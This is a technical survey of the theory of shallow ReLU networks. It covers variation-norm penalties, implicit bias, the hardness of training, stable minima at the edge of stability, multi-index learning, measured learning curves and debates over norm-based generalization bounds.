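Weight decay acts as a penalty on the variation norm, because |η|‖v‖ ≤ (η² + ‖v‖²)/2 and rescaling a neuron can make the two sides equal. For example, if η = 4 and ‖v‖ = 1, the left side, which is the neuron's contribution to the norm, is 4 and the right side is 8.5. Halving η and doubling v lowers the right side to 4 without changing the function. Neyshabur and co-authors pointed out this link, and Savarese and co-authors used it to derive the one-dimensional formula for the norm as a total change of slope.

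Gradient training also does this rescaling by itself. The training loss L doesn't change if we multiply η by a positive number and divide v by it, so

η ∂L/∂η = v · ∂L/∂v.

With very small steps, η² and ‖v‖² therefore change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(η² + ‖v‖²) makes the difference shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the training time, so the two sides of the inequality approach each other.

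At least one best fit under a penalty on the variation norm uses at most n neurons. So a network with at least n neurons finds a best fit if training reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss. But the loss is not convex in the weights of a finite network, so training may stop somewhere else.

### Classification without a penalty

For classification, training can favour a small norm even without weight decay. Suppose the labels y are 1 or −1 and the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). This loss is never zero, so once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its outputs always lowers the loss further. The weights grow without bound, but the function can still converge up to a scale factor.

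Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, show that the trained function, divided by its variation norm, converges to the function h of norm at most 1 that maximises the margin, which is the smallest value of y_i h(x_i) over the training examples. Up to scaling, this is the function f of smallest norm that satisfies y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example.

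The margin matters because the logistic loss is close to e^(−y f(x)) when the outputs are large. If two functions have norm 100 and margins of 0.10 and 0.12, their largest losses on any example are about e^(−10) = 0.000045 and e^(−12) = 0.000006. As the norm grows, the example with the smallest margin accounts for almost all of the loss, so lowering the loss comes to mean raising the margin.

If the hidden weights are frozen and only the output weights are trained, the limit maximises the margin under the kernel norm instead of the variation norm. The difference matters when the target depends on only a few directions. If a function of s directions has variation norm 10 and separates the classes with outputs of size at least 1, the maximum margin under the variation norm is at least 0.1 in every input dimension d, but this guarantee does not extend to the kernel norm.

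The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The network must be infinitely wide, with initial neurons spread uniformly over the sphere and output weights of both signs. The steps must be infinitely small, and training must run forever. In lecture slides, Chizat (2021) also requires identical inputs to have identical labels, and lists technical conditions that include convergence itself. The slides state the result for ReLU networks, but *When does gradient descent with logistic loss find interpolating two-layer networks?* (2020) describes it as a theorem about squared ReLUs.

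An earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach has a similar form and covers convex losses more generally. If the initial neurons are diverse enough and training converges, it converges to a global minimum. Bach and Chizat, in *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks*, call such guarantees qualitative, since they do not bound the number of neurons or the training time, and either could grow exponentially with d. An infinitely wide network starts with neurons near every possible location, whereas training has to find good locations for the neurons of a finite network. Chizat notes that no efficient algorithm is known for the maximum-margin problem.

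### Why searching for neurons is hard

The method that adds one neuron at a time has to find the neuron that best matches the current residual, and this search is NP-hard. However, Bach shows that if every search finds a neuron within a factor κ of the best, a modified version of the method reaches a loss at least as low as that of the best network with norm budget δ/κ. A constant κ would therefore leave all the rates unchanged.

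Finding a neuron within a constant factor of the best is also NP-hard. The argument starts with neurons whose output jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose that half of n examples have residual 1 and half have residual −1. A neuron's score, the sum of the residuals on its active side, is (n/2)(1 − 2e), where e is the share of examples that its hyperplane misclassifies. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2009 that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some hyperplane classifies with 1% error from data on which every hyperplane has at least 49% error. With 1,000 examples, the best neuron scores at least 490 in the first case and at most 10 in the second, so a method that always came within a factor of 40 of the best could tell the cases apart. Their theorem also holds for percentages arbitrarily close to 0 and 50, so the same argument covers every constant factor. A known reduction extends the result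 to ReLU neurons.

Bach found a weaker condition on the search that would still preserve his error bounds, and he tried to meet it by replacing the search with a convex problem. The versions he could analyse run in polynomial time but need a number of examples exponential in d. He left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm avoids this exponential dependence. Drawing neurons at random and using a penalty on absolute output weights to select among them avoids the search, but it generally takes exponentially many neurons.

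NP-hardness concerns the worst possible data, so gradient descent may still succeed on typical data. For some target functions, however, gradient descent must be slow even with unlimited, evenly spread data.

### How fast can the norm grow?

A network can approximate a target of infinite norm only if its own norm grows, and gradient descent increases the norm slowly. Wojtowytsch and E (2020) use this to derive a lower bound on training time in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*

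They write the network as an average over neurons, which is known as mean-field scaling:

f(x) = (1/m) [a₁ max(w₁·x + b₁, 0) + … + a_m max(w_m·x + b_m, 0)].

Let θ_j = (a_j, w_j, b_j), and let R be the risk, which is half the mean squared error. In the limit of small steps, each neuron moves with velocity −m times the gradient of R with respect to θ_j. Two facts follow:

- The risk falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the neurons.
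- If N is the mean of ‖θ_j‖², then √N grows no faster than the root-mean-square speed, because a vector's length cannot change faster than the vector moves.

Together they give d√N/dt ≤ √(−dR/dt). Integrating this and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

√N(t) ≤ √N(0) + √(t (R(0) − R(t))).

So N grows at most in proportion to t. Applying the same argument from a late point in training, when the risk can fall only a little further, shows that N/t tends to zero. By the inequality behind weight decay, the variation norm of the network is at most N/2, so the norm at time t is eventually smaller than t.

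Now take E and Wojtowytsch's Lipschitz function, whose error under a norm budget δ falls no faster than about δ^(−2/(d−2)). Replacing δ with t and squaring gives a risk that falls no faster than about

t^(−4/(d−2)).

If the risk falls at this rate, halving it multiplies the training time needed by 5.7 at d = 12 and by 34 million at d = 102. If the risk falls as a fixed power of t, the norm grows even more slowly, and the exponent improves slightly to 4/(d + 2).

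The bound holds for any number of neurons, including infinitely many, and any number of training examples. If training uses a finite sample, the same argument limits the norm, and a network of limited norm has a large population risk whatever its training loss. As in the approximation result, however, the risk is only known to be large at certain times, which may be very far apart. The argument also requires the initial norm to stay bounded. Under other common scalings, a very wide network starts with a huge norm and can fit the data while its weights barely move. Wojtowytsch and E point out that such a network behaves like a random-feature model and that its norm is too large to guarantee a small estimation error.

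They also trained networks with 1,500 neurons on 20,000 examples in several dimensions. When the target was the difference between the distances to two points, which has finite norm, the risk fell at nearly the same speed in every dimension. It fell noticeably more slowly in higher dimensions for a target with infinite norm, built from the largest coordinate of the input. The norm of the network also grew slowly for this second target, because the inequality allows the norm to grow quickly only while the risk is falling quickly.

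Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, extend the bound to smoother targets. For every whole number β below d/2, they prove that some target with β continuous derivatives has a risk that falls no faster than about t^(−4β/(d−2β)). For d = 100 this gives the following:

| Derivatives β | Risk falls no faster than | Growth of t to halve the risk at this rate |
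|---|---|---|
| 1 | t^(−0.04) | 24 million |
| 5 | t^(−0.22) | 23 |
| 10 | t^(−0.5) | 4 |
| 25 | t^(−2) | 1.4 |

Moderate smoothness therefore weakens the obstacle considerably, although the training time still grows exponentially with d for any fixed β. The proof follows the same steps but uses a new approximation bound for smooth targets.

Na and Yang also consider activations that get steeper as their input grows. For the squared ReLU, whose slope is proportional to its input, the exponent rises from 4β/(d − 2β) to 6β/(d − 2β). At d = 100 and β = 1, halving the risk then multiplies the training time by about 80,000 instead of 24 million. For these activations, the result covers only networks of finite width, and the hard target may depend on the width.

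### Flat minima are not small-norm minima

Real training takes steps of finite size, which might limit the norm in a way that infinitely small steps do not. Near a minimum, the loss along a direction of curvature c behaves like cu²/2, where u is the distance from the minimum. A gradient step of size α multiplies u by 1 − αc. If c is larger than 2/α, the distance grows with every step, so gradient descent can settle only at stable minima, where the largest curvature of the training loss is at most 2/α. In practice the curvature often rises during training until it hovers around this value, a regime called the edge of stability. Larger steps thus lead to flatter minima, and a common explanation for the success of neural networks is that flat minima generalise well.

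In one dimension, flatness works much like a norm limit. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that gradient descent with a typical step size cannot fit noisy labels exactly. The network's error falls at a nearly optimal rate strictly inside the range of the data.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study what happens with more inputs. They prove that for inputs in the unit ball, every stable minimum satisfies

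Σ |η_j| ‖w_j‖ g_j ≤ 1/α − 1/2 + 2√(2L),

where L is the training loss, half the mean squared error. With a step size of 0.9 and a loss near zero, the right-hand side is only about 0.6.

Without the factors g_j, which depend on the data, this would limit the variation norm, apart from a linear part. If neuron j is active on a share p of the examples, g_j is at most p² times the neuron's average input to the ReLU on those examples, times a factor between 1 and √2. (If the opposite side of the neuron's hyperplane gives a smaller value, that value applies instead.) A rarely active neuron adds little curvature because changing its weights affects the loss only through the examples on which it is active. Reducing p from 50% to 1% reduces p² by a factor of 2,500, so the neuron's weights can grow at least that much without making the minimum any sharper.

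In high dimension, many neurons can be of this kind. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball, g_j is of order (1 − t)^(d+2) for a neuron whose hyperplane lies at distance t from the centre. At t = 0.9 and d = 10, this is 10^(−12), whereas weight decay penalizes the neuron in full.

### Upper and lower bounds for stable minima

Liang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of stable minima by splitting the ball into an outer shell of thickness ε and the remaining interior. A neuron that bends the function in the interior has a factor g_j of at least order ε^(d+2), so the norm there is at most of order ε^(−(d+2)) and the known bounds for small-norm networks apply. In the shell they assume the largest possible error, which contributes an amount proportional to the shell's share of the inputs, and this share is of order ε. Choosing ε to balance the two contributions bounds the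 gap between training loss and expected loss by order n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Stable minima therefore generalise as n grows, but very slowly in high dimension.

The shell cannot be ignored, because it contains most of the ball when d is large. At d = 100, 99.4% of the inputs lie in the outer 5% of the radius.

The lower-bound construction places about ε^(−(d−1)) separate caps on the sphere, each of height ε² and width about ε. Each cap gets one neuron, which is zero outside the cap and reaches 1 or −1 at its top. The neuron needs an output weight of ε^(−2), but its factor g_j is only about ε^(2d+4). Summed over all caps, the weighted norm is of order ε^(d+3), while the total unweighted output weight is of order ε^(−(d+1)). For ε = 0.5 and d = 10, ignoring constants, the weighted norm is about 0.0001 and the unweighted total is about 2,000.

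Each cap contains a share of about ε^(d+1) of the inputs. With n = ε^(−(d+1)) noisy examples, there is about one example per cap, which is too few to determine the signs reliably. The resulting mean squared error is of order ε², or n^(−2/(d+1)). The table compares these rates with the minimax rate for small-norm networks:

| Input dimension d | Growth of n to halve the squared error, small norm | Stable minima, at best | Stable minima, guaranteed |
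|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 8 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 45 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10^15 | 10^60 |

The values in the last two columns are far apart, so the true rate is still unknown. The comparison with small-norm networks also needs care, because the lower bound on the squared error concerns the hardest targets with bounded weighted norm, which no method can learn quickly, with or without weight decay. A similar lower bound for the gap between training loss and expected loss shows that some stable networks generalise badly. Neither result proves that gradient descent finds such networks when the target is simple.

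### Neural shattering in experiments

Liang and colleagues' experiments suggest that gradient training does find networks with a small norm. Their target function was linear, so it depended on only one direction and had a small variation norm. They drew the inputs uniformly from the unit ball and added noise of variance 1 to the labels. They trained networks with four times as many neurons as examples, using 32 to 512 examples in one to five dimensions.

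With a step size of 0.2 and no weight decay, the error fell more slowly with the number of examples, n, in higher dimensions. In five dimensions it fell as n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about 1,000 times as many examples. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, it fell faster than n^(−0.5) in every dimension, so halving it would take at most four times as many.

A larger test used 2,048 neurons and 512 examples in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the curvature stayed around 2.2, as expected at the edge of stability. The neurons kept large weights, but each was active on at most about 10% of the examples. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, since the neurons' hyperplanes cut the dataset into small pieces. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance. The error appears to be measured against the noise-free target, which would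 mean the network had fitted most of the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055 and all neurons stayed active.

This comparison changes the step size and the weight decay together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In a further experiment in five dimensions, increasing the step size while keeping the product of step size and number of training steps fixed made more neurons specialise in a few examples, and the weights of the remaining active neurons grew. In another five-dimensional experiment, with less noise, large steps gave even worse results than small ones. Large steps therefore do not appear to substitute for weight decay when the inputs fill a ball.

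### How the shape of the data matters

How easily a network can shatter the data depends on where the inputs lie. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) examines two extremes. In one, all inputs lie exactly on a sphere, so a hyperplane can separate any single input from the rest. A network with at most n neurons can then fit arbitrary labels exactly while the largest curvature stays close to 1, so a step size below 2 does essentially nothing to prevent overfitting.

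At the other extreme, the inputs lie on a few flat pieces of dimension k inside the d-dimensional space. On each piece, only the part of a neuron's weight vector parallel to the piece has any effect, so the extra dimensions offer no new ways to isolate examples. The gap between training loss and expected loss is then at most of order n^(−1/(2k+4)), up to logarithms. The exponent doesn't depend on d, but the constant may.

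In 50 dimensions, with noise of variance 1, the trained network's mean squared distance from the noise-free target was 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines. For inputs on a sphere it was 1.02, so the network had memorised the noise. They also compared images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with Gaussian inputs, using the same target function and 30,000 examples. The network fitted the noise quickly on the Gaussian inputs, but on the digits it trained for tens of thousands of steps without doing so. Images do not lie exactly on flat pieces, so approximate low-dimensional structure seems to be enough to help.

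### Finding the relevant directions

A multi-index target depends on only s directions, and the variation norm adapts to them if training finds the best fit. For Gaussian inputs, which have length about √d, the norm-based bound on the error is of order δ√(d/n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough for a target of fixed norm. Researchers have recently studied how close gradient descent can come to this.

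The first case is a target F(z) that depends on one direction a, with z = a·x. A random unit weight vector has a correlation of only about 1/√d with a, which training has to increase. The difficulty depends on the information exponent k, the smallest degree of a polynomial in z that correlates with the label after all lower degrees have been subtracted. At the start of training, the average pull towards a is proportional to (1/√d)^(k−1). A ReLU neuron has k = 1, so the pull does not vanish as d grows. The target F(z) = z³ − 3z has k = 3, so at d = 1,000 the pull is only about 0.001.

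With squared loss, stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once needs about d examples when k = 1 and about d^(k−1) when k is at least 2. For z³ − 3z, which has k = 3, that is about a million examples at d = 1,000. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes k = 2 as the well-known boundary between easy and hard targets for this kind of training.

Yet a simple method needs only about d examples for this target. The label z³ − 3z exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2, which happens for about 2.3% of examples. Averaging the inputs of those examples therefore reveals the direction a. The generative exponent accounts for methods like this one, which transform the label. It is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve, and here it is 1.

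Gradient descent can transform the labels by itself if it uses an example more than once. The first step on an example shifts the network's output for it by an amount that depends on the label. The next gradient on the same example depends on the shifted output, and therefore on a nonlinear function of the label. This effect matters only if the shift is large enough. Accordingly, *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the learning rate determines which of the two exponents governs the number of examples needed.

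In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) extend the generative exponent to functions that depend on several directions. An algorithm may find the directions in stages, using those it has already found to find the next. The generative leap exponent k* is the exponent of the hardest stage. They give an algorithm that recovers all the directions from about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if k* is below 2, and show that a broad class of polynomial-time methods cannot do better. Trying all possible subspaces would take only about d examples but exponential time.

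Polynomials and ReLU networks have k* ≤ 2, so for them the polynomial-time methods also need only about d examples. The sign of the product of six coordinates is much harder. No polynomial of degree below six correlates with it, so k* = 6, and at d = 1,000 it takes about a billion examples instead of thousands. (This function jumps, so its variation norm is infinite anyway.)

### How close does gradient descent come?

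Damian and colleagues' algorithm is not gradient descent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer can also succeed with about d examples and about d² computing time. An earlier general result for networks needed about d² examples.

Early in training, each step roughly multiplies a neuron's hidden weights by the same matrix, an average of x_i x_iᵀ weighted by a function of the label y_i. For example, with a target z² − 1, the average of y x xᵀ over many examples is 2 in the relevant direction and 0 in all others. Repeated multiplication therefore turns the neurons towards the relevant subspace, as in the power method for computing eigenvectors. Noise from the finite sample remains if training takes too few steps, but after too many, all the neurons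 line up with the strongest direction and lose the others. Zhang and colleagues stop training the hidden weights in between, then fit the output weights.

Their estimate leaves out slowly growing factors. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculate the exact number of examples per input dimension at which a network with fixed output weights should begin to find the relevant directions. They separate the directions that training finds within a few steps from those it does not. If the target treats two directions symmetrically, training generally finds their sum easily but has difficulty finding their difference.

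For the target z², the best efficient algorithm needs 0.5 examples per dimension to find a direction correlated with a. Montanari and Wang predict that a single smooth neuron trained from a random start needs about 6.0 examples per dimension, and simulations in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions match this prediction. Starting from a carefully computed direction reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about five.

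Above the threshold, training can appear to fail for a long time before it succeeds, a pattern known as grokking. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. The neuron later turned towards the right direction, and the gap between the two losses closed. Montanari and Wang explain this delay by the curvature of the training loss. After the first phase, the gradient is small, but above the threshold the loss has a direction of negative curvature that points partly towards a, and the neuron slowly moves along it. They prove when this direction appears. They hypothesize that gradient descent then follows it, and their simulations support this.

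These positive results treat s as a constant, so they don't remove the curse of dimensionality within the relevant subspace. They also assume Gaussian inputs and simplify the training. Zhang and colleagues train the layers one after the other, require a polynomial target whose directions can all be found in one stage, and use a smooth activation with zero slope at the origin, which excludes the ReLU. Montanari and Wang train only the hidden weights. Much less is known about ordinary training of ReLU networks. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) notes that nobody had fully described the loss landscape and the course of training even for a target with two ReLU neurons, which combines an easy direction with a harder one.

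## Do the rates predict the errors of trained networks?

MNIST's images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. At d = 784, Bach's bound for Lipschitz targets falls like n^(−1/787), so halving the bound takes 2^787, or about 10^237, times as many images. Ignoring constants, the bound is still 0.99 with 60,000 training images. In practice, five to ten times as many images are enough to halve the error.

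### Measured learning curves

A learning curve shows how the error on new examples falls as n grows. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured such curves for two tasks: telling odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and telling small colour photographs of five kinds of object from those of five other kinds in CIFAR10. Two kernels gave nearly the same exponents, and so did regression and classification. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 50,000 neurons on MNIST.

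| Setting | Error falls like | Growth of n to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bach's bound, d = 784 | n^(−0.0013) | 10^237 |
| Minimax squared error for Lipschitz targets, d = 784 | n^(−0.0025) | 10^118 |
| Kernel methods on MNIST | n^(−0.4) | 6 |
| Network with one hidden layer on MNIST | n^(−0.35) | 7 |
| Kernel methods on CIFAR10 | n^(−0.1) | 1,000 |

Spigler and colleagues also list published exponents for deep networks. These range from 0.3 to 0.5 for classifying photographs and from 0.06 to 0.09 for language modelling. With the language modelling exponents, halving the error takes at least 2,000 times as much data.

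The measurements are consistent with both Bach's bound and the minimax rate. Bach's bound limits the error of the best fit within the budget for every Lipschitz target and every distribution of inputs, and the minimax rate concerns the hardest target in the class, so a particular target can be far easier. But the measurements show that the worst-case exponent is useless for predicting errors on images.

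The opposite assumption, that the target has a finite norm for the kernel in use, is too optimistic. Theory would then guarantee an exponent of 1/2, but both measured kernel exponents are smaller. Real images seem to lie between the merely Lipschitz and finite-norm cases.

### Low dimension and smoothness

One explanation is that images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension k, the typical distance from an input to its nearest neighbour shrinks like n^(−1/k). Spigler and colleagues measured this distance in random subsets of the data and found k ≈ 15 for MNIST and k ≈ 35 for CIFAR10.

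Low dimension is not enough unless the target is also fairly smooth. In 15 dimensions, the minimax squared error for Lipschitz targets falls like n^(−2/17), so halving it still takes about 360 times as many examples. For random targets of smoothness β, Spigler and colleagues derive a squared error of order n^(−2β/k), provided the kernel is smooth enough. The measured exponents then correspond to β = 3 for MNIST and β = 1.75 for CIFAR10. Using the number of pixels for k would put both values above 150, which they consider unrealistic.

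Putting these numbers into the rate for norm-bounded networks, n^(−2β/(k+2β)), gives exponents of 0.29 for MNIST and 0.09 for CIFAR10, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1. This is encouraging but a weak test, because the values of β came from the same learning curves. The rate also allows for noisy labels and assumes that the surface is flat.

On a flat surface, k replaces d in Bach's rates for the variation norm. His theorem gives no such rate for curved surfaces, and the surface of digit images is almost certainly curved. Curvature was not a problem for the kernels in these experiments, because their accuracy depends mainly on the distance between neighbouring examples. The low dimension of the data therefore helps explain why images are learnable, but it gives no reason to prefer networks to kernels.

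Spigler and colleagues also tested a more general idea, that a kernel method can learn roughly the first n components of the target in a basis that depends on the kernel and the data, and that its error is the total size of the remaining components. They estimated these components from the labelled images and predicted exponents of 0.36 and 0.07. This works well, but computing the components requires the labels, so the method describes the data more than it explains it. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) proves an exact formula for a related model. The formula reproduces learning curves on several realistic datasets, including curves for features that a deep network has learned. But it takes those features as given, so it cannot predict which features training will produce.

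### When the kernel beats the network

The variation norm is never larger than the kernel norm, so for the same budget, the best network is always at least as good as the best kernel function. But *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method based on the variation norm can still generalise worse than one based on the kernel norm.

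They compare two kinds of training. In feature learning, the hidden weights move substantially. The trained network is modeled as the function of smallest variation norm that fits all the examples. In lazy training, either all the weights move slightly or only the output weights move, and the network behaves like a kernel method. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel in the first case and the random-feature kernel from the definition of the kernel norm in the second.

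The inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere of dimension d, and the labels have no noise. The target is a random function of smoothness β that varies equally in all directions and satisfies the parity condition. In this report's notation, the predicted squared errors are:

- n^(−min(2β, d+3)/d) for feature learning,
- n^(−min(2β, 2d+2)/d) for the neural tangent kernel,
- n^(−min(2β, 2d+6)/d) for the random-feature kernel.

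All three agree for rough targets. For smoother ones, feature learning is the first to stop improving. At d = 10, the number of examples must grow by these factors to cut the squared error to a tenth:

| Smoothness β | Feature learning | Neural tangent kernel | Random-feature kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 13 or more | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

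Feature learning stops improving at β = (d + 3)/2, which is also Bach's threshold for a finite norm. The kernel therefore outperforms feature learning on the targets that are easy according to the norm-based theory.

The reason is that both methods fit a weighted sum of about n copies of one shape. For feature learning the shape is a neuron, and for lazy training it is a kernel function centred on an example. With n examples, either method recovers the target's components up to a degree of about n^(1/d). At higher degrees, the fitted function contains essentially random components, whose size depends on the shape. A neuron has a kink, so its high-degree components decay slowly, like λ_k. The random-feature kernel averages over neurons in all directions, which smooths out the kinks, so its components decay faster, like λ_k².

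For example, a constant target on the circle has a variation norm of only π, but its minimum-norm exact representation spreads the weight evenly over all directions. Fitting n examples takes at most n neurons, and the minimum-norm fit is a chain of arcs joined by kinks, which matches the target at the examples and bulges between them. On the circle, the predicted squared error is n^(−4) for both feature learning and the neural tangent kernel. On the sphere in five-dimensional space, it is n^(−1.75) for feature learning and n^(−2.5) for the kernel.

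Petrini and colleagues derived their exponents without a rigorous proof, but their simulations match the predictions for constant targets in two, three and five dimensions and for random targets of varying smoothness. On the circle with many examples, feature learning fell short of the prediction because training had not finished. They also trained networks from very small initial weights without a penalty. These networks did not reach the minimum norm, but their final number of distinct neurons was still proportional to n, and the predicted exponents held.

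The result is consistent with Parhi and Nowak's theorem that networks outperform all linear methods. Their theorem concerns the hardest targets of bounded norm, with noisy labels, and the hardest targets for a kernel vary sharply in a few directions. Petrini and colleagues' random targets have no preferred directions for the neurons to align with.

### Invariance in images

Petrini and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, using fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every pixel. Lazy training generalised better than feature learning. They used the exact neural tangent kernel for lazy training, and for feature learning they averaged networks of width 1,000 over several random starts.

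They suspected that small deformations were responsible. Slightly stretching a picture of a shirt does not make it a picture of trousers, so a good classifier's output should hardly change. They measured how much each trained function changed when a deformation moved every pixel by about one position, relative to its change under random noise of the same size. On all three datasets, the kernel was less sensitive to deformations. On Fashion-MNIST, it was also less sensitive to shifting the whole image by one pixel.

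Feature learning did have the advantage that Bach's theory predicts. When the researchers added noise to the pixels at the edge of Fashion-MNIST images, which rarely matter for the class, the network learned to ignore the noise and the kernel did not. But the kernel still had the lower error overall. So targets with few relevant directions, which the variation norm handles best, are at most a partial explanation for the learning curves on images.

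The evidence on deformations is a correlation, because nobody changed the sensitivity to deformations alone and measured the effect on error. Still, it fits the theory well, because the variation norm doesn't treat this kind of invariance specially. A network can ignore a pixel by setting its weights to zero, but needs many neurons that balance each other to ignore all small deformations. Similarly, Petrini (2023) writes in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* that shallow networks learn to ignore irrelevant linear directions but can do poorly at learning to ignore rotations and deformations.

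### Are norm-based bounds informative?

An alternative to comparing exponents is to train a network, measure its norm and compute the bound on its error. A bound of 1 or more on the share of misclassified examples is called vacuous because it holds for any classifier.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, measured the path norm of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on about 1.27 million photographs. The path norm is calculated by multiplying the absolute weights along each route from an input to an output, then adding up the products. For a network with one hidden layer under Bach's ℓ1 scaling, it equals the sum of the absolute output weights. Gonon and colleagues' bound, which extends Bach's, would be informative for a path norm of up to about 10, but the measured value was 1.3 × 10^30.

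Removing small weights and retraining brought the path norm down to about 10^17 after 19 rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the smaller network was more accurate than the original. Good accuracy therefore does not require a huge norm, though 10^17 is no more useful as a bound than 10^30. These figures are weak evidence about networks with a single hidden layer, because the path norm multiplies weights across all 18 layers.

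In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on networks with one hidden layer, three published norm-based bounds fell at best like n^(−0.066), where n is the number of training images, while the test error fell like n^(−0.35). At these rates, halving the best bound would take about 36,000 times as many images, compared with 7 times as many for the error. The bounds fell slowly because the weights grew with n, which cancelled most of the benefit of the extra data. In networks with more layers, the bounds rose like n^(0.68) when each update used one example. When each update used 32 examples, they fell like n^(−0.23), an exponent about half that of the error.

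A bound that is numerically too large could still rank networks correctly. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that for networks with one hidden layer, the existing measures grow with the number of neurons, although wider networks generalise better. A new measure based on the distance from the initial weights shrinks with width.
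- *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives a bound for very wide networks that one can compute from the data alone. It correctly separates real labels from random ones.
- In a larger comparison, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), many norm-based measures were larger for the networks that generalised better.
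- Gonon and colleagues point out that the path norm did better than products of layer norms in such comparisons, since it correlated positively with the error. But it struggled when the networks differed in depth, and they found no clear trend with n.

This assessment has changed little since. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, or impossible to compute. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that the bounds require the norm after training, which theory cannot yet predict, so they cannot be used to forecast a learning curve.

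Progress has come from other kinds of bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives informative bounds for trained networks without altering them. The bound in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) doesn't use measures of network complexity. It came close to the test error on 20 to 200 MNIST images for specially constructed shallow networks, but was less accurate for networks trained from random weights.

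### The dispute over uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of norm. The estimation bounds in this report control the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over a class of functions. This approach is called uniform convergence, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes as the central result of statistical learning theory. Shrinking the class can tighten such a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible, to the functions that training produces on typical datasets, and show that the bound can still be vacuous.

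Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal the label y and many more that contain only noise. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which adds up the inputs multiplied by their labels. On a training example, the informative part contributes 4 to the correct answer and the memorised noise contributes about 32. On a new example, the informative part still contributes 4, but the noise is unrelated to the noise in the training data. With about 1,000 times as many noise coordinates as training examples, the new noise contributes only about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is nearly always right on new examples.

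Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets them all wrong. Yet the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound must cover this classifier on nearly all typical datasets, including the reversed one, so it must allow for a gap of almost 1.

They found the same effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. The test error fell like n^(−0.5), where n is the number of training points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

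This argument assumes training without weight decay, and Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay. In the linear example, the norm of the weights grows like √n, so a bound of the form δ/√n never shrinks. The argument does not affect Yang and Zhou's theorems, because they control the norm explicitly.

The argument also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training loss can be both above and below the expected loss. The reversed dataset has a high training loss and a low expected loss, so the gap is in the harmless direction. For a single known distribution, a one-sided bound always exists, because in the class of all functions with expected loss at most ε, the expected loss can never exceed the training loss by more than ε. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes this limitation its main reply to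 Nagarajan and Kolter.

But constructing that class requires knowing the distribution. In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) show that one-sided bounds fail too if a bound must work for a whole family of distributions. They also prove that learning can succeed in such a case, for a network with one hidden layer and a label that depends on two hidden directions among many noisy ones. Any network whose margin is close enough to the largest possible generalises well, while one with half that margin may fail completely. Norm-based rates usually ignore constant factors, so they can miss this difference.

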